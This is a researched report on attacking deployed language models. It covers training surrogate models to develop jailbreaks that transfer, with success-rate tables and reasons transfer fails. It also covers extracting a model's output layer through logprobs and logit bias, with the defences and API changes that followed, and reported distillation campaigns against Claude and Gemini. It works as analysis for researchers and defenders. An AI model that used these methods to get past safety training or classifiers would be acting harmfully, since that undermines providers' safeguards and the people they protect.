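|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard | A | 0% | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard | B | 32% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, realistic | A | 0% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, realistic | B | 17% | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini, standard | A | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini, standard | B | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, realistic | A | 0% | 2% | 0% |
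| GPT-4o mini, realistic | B | 3% | 5% | 5% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,000 ordinary prompts made a large difference. Another 19,000 roughly doubled method A's success but had no effect on method B's. GPT-4o mini was much more resistant. On the standard list, method B's successes rose from 15 to 20 and then 25, a small gain on a small sample. On the realistic list, they rose from two out of 60 to three.

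A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 1,000 prompts and combined the surrogate with a second technique. Training the surrogate raised the success rate from 6% to 26% in one configuration and from 38% to 52% in another.

The choice of starting model mattered more than the number of prompts. Mu and colleagues trained five open models on the same 20,000 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and attacked each with method A. The attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on every surrogate. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, attacks developed on one surrogate succeeded 92% of the time, the figure in the table, while attacks developed on the other four never succeeded.

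The results also depended on the surrogate's training method. With a different training method and the same starting model, method A succeeded on 66% of the standard requests after 1,000 prompts and on none after 20,000, so more queries can evidently make a surrogate worse for attacks. The 92% figure also depends on the scoring method. A simpler check for stock refusal phrases scored the same result at 52%.

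These targets are now old, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini shows how quickly such rates can go out of date. Still, the study makes it hard to defend any single figure for how many prompts are enough. For one combination of target, starting model and method, 1,000 prompts raised success from 32% to 80%, but with a different starting model, 20,000 prompts did not help.

Mu and colleagues also compared their approach with a method that attacks the target directly. The direct method averaged 140 queries per harmful request and succeeded on 84% of requests. The surrogate route with method B averaged 23 queries and succeeded on 80%. Its average is that low only because the 1,000 training queries were divided among 50 requests. Attacking a single request would have taken 1,003 queries.

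### Why attacks fail to transfer

Attacks that almost always worked on the surrogate but never on the target are a sign of overfitting. Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that much of an automatically generated attack's effect depends on quirks of the parameters it was optimised on. A search that can make millions of comparisons on the surrogate will find quirks that no other model has.

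This fits Angell and colleagues' emphasis on shared representations, because an attack can transfer only if it exploits something the two models have in common. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer.

The overlap is greatest when two models descend from the same one. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models made by further training a common open model. It used the original's internal representations to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to a descendant that wasn't used to build the predictor, with an accuracy of around 75% or higher. A company that builds its product on an open-weight model therefore gives attackers a good surrogate, which they can get without querying the product.

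Some attacks fail to transfer for a more basic reason. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal vectors directly. Its example is two networks that compute the same function using different internal vectors. The first turns an input x into a vector φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second rotates both φ(x) and the weights in the same way, so every output stays the same.

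Any change to the input affects both networks identically, so an attack that changes only the input transfers perfectly. But a change δ to the internal vector shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. In two dimensions, for example, if w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, then Qδ is (0, 1), and the output shifts by 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

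With a random rotation in H dimensions, the second network's shift is, on average, about √(2/(πH)) the size of the first's, and it is equally likely to go in the right or wrong direction. For the 4,096-number vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 1.2%, so the attack has almost no effect on the second network even though the two networks behave identically.

Experiments on real models gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues optimised vectors that replaced part of a language model's input and made the model comply with harmful requests. The vectors mostly had no effect on other models, except those whose representations were closely aligned with the original model's.

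This offers little reassurance to a provider whose users send text, because every model accepts text. When Gupta and colleagues made text jailbreaks against two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. The jailbreaks tended to transfer better between models built on the same underlying language model.

Images are a less clear case. A model that accepts both images and text usually has a separate component that converts images into internal vectors, so altering an image is closer to altering those vectors directly than altering text is. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, uses this to explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks. Such attacks can still transfer if the models' internal geometries are similar.

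Recent tests show that some attacks on multimodal systems do transfer to commercial models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes attacks built with the help of an open model, Qwen3-VL, without querying the targets. They succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers probed each target itself while building the attacks, the rates were 97%, 85% and 70%.

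Access to the target therefore added only four to six percentage points. The researchers used those queries to guide individual attacks, not to train a copy, so the comparison doesn't measure what a trained surrogate would add, but it does show how strong the no-query baseline can be. The rates may not last. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), another study of attacks built on open models, warns against applying results from one model version to others in the same family.

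### From open models to deployed systems

The largest target that Angell and colleagues copied had 27 billion parameters. A frontier model is probably much larger, so the size gap between an attacker's surrogate and its target would be wider than in any of their pairs. Angell and colleagues suspect that a surrogate's capacity limits how closely training can align it with a target, which would make a frontier model harder to imitate. The largest of their three pairs showed the biggest gain in transfer, but the surrogate and target grew together across the pairs, and three pairs are too few to establish a trend.

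Angell and colleagues also draw on the hypothesis that models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If it is right, attacks should transfer more easily between frontier models and good open ones. Copying would then add less, because the surrogate would already be close to the target before training. The experiments within a single model family are consistent with this, since training barely changed the similarity.

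The attacks used in these studies are another reason for caution. Angell said in the talk that the automated method behind the new attempts no longer works well on most current models, so an attack that transfers 50% better may still be weak.

Many providers also run classifiers, separate from the model, that check users' prompts, the model's answers, or both, and block anything that looks dangerous. A surrogate trained on ordinary answers contains no copy of these classifiers. The classifiers seldom block harmless prompts, so the answers carry almost no information about the boundary between what they allow and what they block. An attacker could learn more by sending prompts near that boundary, but the provider would see them.

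If 40 of every 100 attacks developed on a surrogate would work on the target model without its classifiers, and the classifiers stop 95% of those 40, only two of the 100 would get through. The attacker couldn't use the surrogate to find out which two.

Angell and colleagues conclude that providers should put more effort into such external safeguards. Safety training changes the model's weights, and they argue that an attacker can learn enough about the trained model from its harmless answers to undermine that training. Providers can audit and update a separate classifier without retraining the model. This recommendation is untested, because their experiments didn't include any such classifiers.

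To estimate how visible their attacks were, Mu and colleagues ran every prompt through a small, openly available jailbreak detector. It flagged all the final prompts from method A, including those behind the 92% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A provider that blocked every prompt this detector flagged would have stopped that attack completely. Method B was harder to detect, with about half of its final prompts flagged after 1,000 training queries.

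The detector flagged about five of the 20,000 ordinary prompts that Mu and colleagues had used for training, a false positive rate of roughly 0.03%. Most of the 20,000 were short, simple instructions from a public dataset. Real customers also ask about medicines, security flaws and violent fiction, and a detector would probably flag more of those prompts by mistake.

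## Token probabilities and the 2024 extraction of a model's output layer

Those surrogates learned from text alone. Until early 2024, OpenAI and Google also let API customers read token probabilities and adjust the scores behind them. Two groups of researchers independently found that this access exposed part of a model's internal structure. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same weakness to estimate the size of the vectors inside gpt-3.5-turbo.

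Both groups extracted facts about the target model, but neither built a surrogate or used one in an attack, so their results are only indirectly relevant to attacks.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

A language model turns a prompt into a hidden vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The final layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce one logit per token. Vocabularies are much larger than widths. For example, the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

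Here is an invented model with four tokens and a width of two. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row of W and the hidden vector, so the logit for "fish" on the first prompt is 1·2 + 1·1 = 3.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, hidden vector (2, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 3) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
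| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Suppose an outsider can see the logits but not W or the hidden vectors. The four logits for prompt 3 are exactly twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. The logits for any fourth prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns, because they come from a hidden vector with only two numbers. The outsider can therefore find the width by adding prompts until the number of linearly independent columns stops growing, which here happens at two.

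In general, the logit vectors for n prompts form the columns of a matrix Q, and the hidden vectors form the columns of a matrix H, so Q = W·H. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors. If the width is h, then W has h columns and H has h rows, so the rank of Q is at most h. It equals h when W and H both have rank h. Carlini and colleagues found that this held for all the larger models they tested, given slightly more than h prompts.

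APIs return logprobs instead of logits, but this doesn't prevent the extraction. For any one prompt, the two differ by the same constant for every token, and subtracting the prompt's average logprob from each of its logprobs removes that constant.

Because of rounding errors, real columns never combine exactly. Both groups therefore computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the data lies along each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values drop almost to zero. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and came within one of the true width on five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768 and found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

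An attacker can also recover W from the same data, up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix. In the example, doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave all the logits unchanged, so an attacker could not distinguish the two versions by querying the model. The two networks with rotated internal vectors that Gupta and colleagues described have the same ambiguity.

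### What the extraction cost

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission and deleted the data afterwards. They extracted the full output layer only from ada and babbage, two small models that OpenAI has since retired. The costs they give for extracting the full layer from the other models are estimates.

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost | Cost of the full layer |
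|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two widths. Recovering the full layer took up to 20 million queries for ada and 40 million for babbage. This takes more queries than finding the width because the attacker has to learn the logit of every token in the vocabulary, rather than those of slightly more than h tokens. Apart from the unknown matrix, the typical error in the recovered weights was below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the tests on open models.

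The number of queries is a poor predictor of cost. Carlini and colleagues paid $12 for up to 40 million queries, each sending and receiving only a few tokens, while Wallace and colleagues would have paid Google $12,803 to translate 4.5 million sentences.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. They say this cost less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They took the width to be 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measured width. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. They guessed that the model used around 7 billion parameters for each token, like other models of the same width, and possibly had many more in total.

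The estimate of 4,096 is less certain than the widths OpenAI confirmed because it assumes that the width is a power of two. OpenAI didn't always follow that convention, since the width of babbage-002 is 1,536.

### How the interface changes the number of queries

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but a customer could obtain the others by using logit bias to push any token into the top five. The researchers measured how many queries they needed to recover each logit under different restrictions, and how precisely they recovered it. The table gives their most efficient method for each interface.

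| What the API offers | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs and logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| Top logprob only and logit bias | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| Logit bias and no logprobs | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

With the top five logprobs, each query revealed four new logits. Without logprobs, the customer learns only which token ranks highest after the logits are adjusted. That raises the number of queries needed almost fifteenfold but doesn't stop the extraction.

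Without logprobs, the information in each reply limits how few queries an attack can use. OpenAI's API allowed biases on at most 300 tokens per request, and a reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits of information. If a logit can lie anywhere in a range 100 units wide, finding it to b bits of precision takes at least (log₂ 100 + b)/8.2 queries. For 18 bits, the minimum is about three, close to the researchers' 3.7. This calculation assumes that logits are spread evenly over the range, but real logits probably cluster, which would lower the minimum somewhat.

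Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, mapping the space of possible outputs would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without them. In practice, OpenAI's API gave slightly different probabilities when they repeated a prompt, which made collection harder and raised the estimate with logprobs to $2,724.

Once someone has mapped the space, getting each further set of probabilities takes far fewer API calls. In the four-token example, an outsider who knows the logits for prompts 1 and 2 needs only the "cat" and "dog" logits for prompt 3, since those logits, 3 and −1, determine the other two. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this cuts the calls needed for a full set of probabilities from 25,000 to about 800. Someone has to map the space only once and can then share the result.

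Logit bias leaks slightly more than either group thought. In exact arithmetic, it can reveal only the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit, such as changing 2, 1 and 0 to 12, 11 and 10, does not affect the model's behaviour. But computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on their size. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that this rounding can change which token the model outputs, and so reveal the constant. Under their assumptions about the number format and the range of the logits, the method recovers a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries. They tested it on 11 public models, and in a separate experiment recovered a small model's whole output layer from tokens alone. They did not test a commercial service. As a fix, they proposed subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding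 the bias. This hides the constant without changing any probability, but the differences between logits can still leak.

### When the API returns only text

Every method in the table needs logit bias. Without either logit bias or logprobs, an outsider has to estimate token probabilities by counting how often each token is sampled, which is not a feasible way to extract this layer.

If a token has probability p, an estimate from n independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a token with a probability of 10%, reaching a standard error of one percentage point takes 0.1 × 0.9/0.01² = 900 samples. A single logprob gives the probability immediately and more precisely.

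Rare tokens take many more queries to measure, because the accuracy of a logit depends on the error relative to the token's probability. Estimating a logprob to within about 0.1 requires estimating the probability to within about 10% of its value. An estimate with an error of one percentage point is therefore useless for a token whose probability is 0.01%.

| Probability of the token | Samples for a 10% relative error |
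|---|---|
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.01% | about 1 million |
| 0.0001% | about 100 million |

In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average probability is 0.001%. The rank argument requires estimates for more than h tokens on each of more than h prompts, with errors far below 0.1. Halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many samples.

Sampling settings can also prevent an outsider from estimating token probabilities by repeating a query. At temperature 0, repeated queries reveal almost nothing about any token except the most likely one. A setting called top-p makes the model sample only from the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 98%, most of the tokens that share the remaining 2% will never appear, however often the outsider repeats the query. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum,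 one developer reported that some GPT-5 models had rejected any top-p value except 0.98. However, Carlini and colleagues warned that giving users free control over temperature and similar settings could leak logits through a series of queries.

Reasoning models add another obstacle because the first word of the answer depends on the reasoning trace before it, which usually differs between attempts. Repeating the query nine hundred times therefore gives an estimate of an average over many traces, which doesn't correspond to any single logit vector.

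A surrogate trained on text does not necessarily need 900 times as many queries as one trained on logprobs. Training on a sampled answer raises the surrogate's probability for the tokens in it. Averaged over the target's possible answers, this has the same effect as training on the target's full probabilities. Each sample is noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of different prompts, and a new prompt is generally more useful for training than repeating an old one. Angell and colleagues and Mu and colleagues each improved transfer by training surrogates on chat models' answers without logprobs. Using logprobs might have achieved the same improvement with fewer prompts, but neither group tested that.

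### What the remedies cost ordinary users

Removing logit bias is the simplest remedy. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full probabilities from an API that doesn't offer it. But customers use logit bias to block unwanted words, to keep answers in a required format and to imitate fine-tuning on models whose weights they can't change. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes how a developer can imitate fine-tuning by learning one fixed set of biases that favours some tokens and suppresses others. As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggested letting customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores. Customers could then still block words and enforce some formats.

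A provider could instead keep both features but forbid using them in the same request. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack was ten times cheaper with both, so the ban would make extraction more expensive but not prevent it. The ban would mainly affect people who use the features together, such as a developer who restricts a classifier to its permitted labels and wants its confidence in each.

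Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate, but it does the same to every logprob that an honest customer reads. The noise must also stay the same whenever someone repeats a prompt, or they could average it away. Carlini and colleagues wondered whether providers already add enough noise by accident when they store weights at low precision to save memory. They tested a Llama model with 7 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. The attack found the same width with the same number of queries each time. (Providers can also alter sampled text to spoil a copy's training, which is a different defence with different costs.)

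Another proposal is to limit how many logit-bias requests the API accepts for any one prompt. Few ordinary customers send the same prompt with hundreds of different biases, so the limit would rarely affect their work. But it would affect their privacy, because the provider would have to keep a record of everyone's prompts and, since an attacker can open several accounts, pool those records across customers. The limit also can't depend on the model's true width, or it would reveal that width.

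The remaining options change the model. Developers could insert a non-linear step into the final layer so that the rank argument fails, but this requires a very large additional matrix. They could also disguise the model's width by adding weights that contain only random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. The added weights are too small to change the model's predictions much.

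Finlayson and colleagues doubted that providers should close the leak. The space of a model's possible outputs works as a fingerprint. They compared one output from Pythia, a small open model, with versions of the model saved at different points in training, and the output fitted only the version that had produced it. A customer could use this to discover that a provider had changed a model without announcing it, or that a company was selling an open model in breach of its licence. They thought these benefits outweighed the harm, because knowing the width doesn't let a competitor rebuild the model. Carlini and colleagues worried more about later attacks that might recover more than one layer. Extraction hasn't gone much further so far, which supports Finlayson and colleagues' view of the harm, but few customers seem to have a practical way to carry out such audits.

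### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return now

According to Carlini and colleagues' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited requests that combine logprobs with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

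These changes made extraction more expensive but didn't rule it out. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a study of recovering hidden prompts, describes an OpenAI API that still offered logit bias, the option of always taking the most likely token, and that token's logprob. With these, a customer could find the logprob of any token through repeated requests.

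The spread of reasoning models has since restricted access to token probabilities much further. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, none of the company's reasoning models from o1-preview to GPT-5 returned logprobs. OpenAI's ban on logprob settings doesn't apply when reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run that way, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't.

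Logprobs can be unreliable even with reasoning off. In the thread about GPT-5.2, a developer tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the logprob of the chosen token, but only GPT-5.1 also returned logprobs for several alternatives. The other three gave a server error when alternatives were requested. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4-mini.

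Google has both expanded and restricted access to logprobs. At one point it capped logprob requests so tightly that a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached the daily maximum after three calls. In July 2025 it introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, recommended them for building more reliable applications. Google then withdrew them from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return logprobs. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them at that point. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports from Google's migration guide that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite also ignore temperature and top-p, which gives users less control over sampling.

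Anthropic offers the least access. Developers can call Claude through OpenAI's software library, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs and logit bias among the settings that Claude's API ignores. The API also allows only one answer per request. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and the API reduces higher values to 1, so customers can sample only at temperature 1. Setting top-p can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

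These restrictions have disrupted ordinary developers' work. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes a developer's classifier that stopped working on the day Google withdrew logprobs from two preview models. Another developer lost the logprobs used to score how confident each answer was after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked other users for a substitute.

### What one layer is worth to an attacker

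The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it is 0.4%. The missing layers read the prompt and compute the hidden vector. Without them, the final layer can't answer or refuse a question, so an attacker can't search it for jailbreaks.

The method doesn't extend to the other layers. The rank argument works because only a matrix multiplication separates the hidden vector from the logits. The earlier layers contain non-linear steps, and even one breaks the argument. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way around this, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer. They suggested that knowing this layer might improve other attacks on the same model, but they did not test any.

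The width could be slightly more useful because it hints at the target's size, which might help an attacker choose a similar open model as a surrogate. But it doesn't indicate which family of models the target most resembles, and in Mu and colleagues' experiments, whether attacks transferred at all depended on the choice of starting model.

An attacker who wants a surrogate would therefore gain little from this extraction, even if every API still allowed it. Full probabilities could be more useful as training data, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated that each set took hundreds of calls, even after the initial mapping. Each set also described only one token position, while an ordinary query returns a whole answer.

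### Learning a whole model from its logits

The rank argument covers only the next token. Theorists have recently studied whether a similar structure extends to everything a model might write after a prompt. If it does, logits could reveal far more than one layer.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a larger matrix of logits. Each row is a prompt, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the candidate token's logit after the model has read the prompt and continuation. The model's non-linear layers process the prompt and continuation together, so the final layer does not force this matrix to have a low rank.

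The researchers found that low-rank matrices approximated it well across a wide range of open models. This structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early. They used it to generate a coherent reply to a prompt by expressing the prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, and using the model's logits on those. They note that this method might get around filters that inspect prompts, so it could be relevant to jailbreaks, but it requires access to logits.

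If the matrix had rank exactly d, then d numbers would capture everything about a prompt needed to predict what the model writes next. A much simpler model could then reproduce the target by storing these numbers and updating them with a matrix multiplication after each token.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an algorithm can learn a language model whose logits have low rank, even when the rank is only approximately low. The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The guarantee covers the copy's whole distribution of outputs, so in principle the copy has fidelity as well as capability. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) had proved a similar result for models whose probabilities, rather than logits,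 have low rank. These include hidden Markov models, which are too simple to write meaningful text.

The 2025 proof makes two demanding assumptions. One is that the approximation error falls at least as fast as 1/d^C, where d is the rank and C is some large constant. Golowich and colleagues measured the error on OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion parameters, and found that it fell as roughly 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as large. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the models they measured, though it does identify what would have to be true for copying to be provably efficient.

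A simplified version of the algorithm worked on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced mostly readable sentences, with errors such as "One day was a little girl", which is far less than copying a chat model's refusals would require.

The other assumption is that the algorithm can request the logits of the entire vocabulary after any text it chooses. Sampled text would not be enough, because even a model of rank two can encode a noisy parity problem. In such a problem, each example is a string of zeros and ones, labeled by whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd, and some labels are wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions from random examples alone.

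That result describes the worst case, and the surrogates trained on text show that an approximate copy can be useful without that guarantee. But a provable copy of this kind needs logits. Claude and the Gemini 3 models don't return the logprobs an outsider could use to reconstruct those logits, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models support logprobs only with reasoning turned off.

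## Large distillation campaigns and the effect of rate limits

API users can still collect a model's text after the provider removes logprobs. Several companies have reportedly done this on a very large scale to train competing models. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and three US security agencies published details of these distillation campaigns. Their figures are the best public evidence of how many answers an outsider can collect from a frontier model before the provider steps in.

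### What Google, Anthropic and the US government reported

On 12 February, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the range of questions suggested that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's reasoning traces. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, without naming any.

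In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the prompts were for tasks Claude was unusually good at, such as writing software and using tools. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

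A larger accusation followed in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

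| Accused | Target | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | Gemini | over 100,000 | not given |
| DeepSeek | Claude | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | over 3.4 million | hundreds, part of the same 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Claude | over 13 million | part of the same 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Claude | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published their own account, the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added two more Chinese companies, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed which versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each of the six had copied since late 2024. Its totals, billions of tokens and millions of exchanges, are too vague to compare with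 Anthropic's.

None of these figures counts training examples. In some of DeepSeek's exchanges, for instance, Claude graded answers, and a developer can use such grades to train another model without copying Claude's text. In other exchanges, Claude may have written practice tasks or cleaned up existing data.

### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic based its February accusations on network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's activity fitted the company's published product plans. This is reasonable evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check most of it.

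The advisory is only partly independent confirmation, since some of its details, such as MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours, also appear in Anthropic's post. Its lists of copied models go further than anything Anthropic had published, but they contain oddities. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but they also say it copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can distil without a fraudulent account because OpenAI publishes its weights.

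The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory gives no direct evidence even of awareness.

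The counts may also include exchanges for ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a programmer there who only wants help with code has to break its rules to use Claude. The advisory mentions that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. Anthropic said that the prompts in the three February campaigns differed clearly from normal use in volume, structure and focus, but it didn't estimate how many of the exchanges were distillation.

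Critics have also pointed to the accusers' interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and used its February post to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. It argued that distilling at this scale takes advanced chips, so Chinese labs' progress doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. It sent its June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026), in Ars Technica, made a similar complaint about Google's disclosure, describing it as a company's assessment of threats to its own products, with Google as both victim and hero.

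These interests cast more doubt on some claims than on others. Anthropic can count exchanges and accounts in its own logs, and nobody has offered different numbers. It is much less able to judge how much those exchanges contributed to a rival's model.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a commerce ministry statement that called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. Chinese officials had privately told American officials in July, at talks in Chengdu, that distillation was standard practice, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.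 None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

The ministry has a point about how common the practice is. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) cites that testimony and argues that "theft" is the wrong word, because a distiller never takes the weights and because copyright, patent and trade secret law mostly don't cover a model's ordinary outputs. The alleged campaigns differ in their use of false accounts to get around bans and regional restrictions, and Sokhansanj thinks American computer-fraud law could apply to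 that conduct.

### How much the copying helped

Sources disagree about how much these campaigns contributed to Chinese developers' models. The advisory calls distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work disputed this in the same investigation, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

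In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the American researcher Nathan Lambert analyzed the February figures and judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each of their exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000. One training set for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. He thought that as much data as Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

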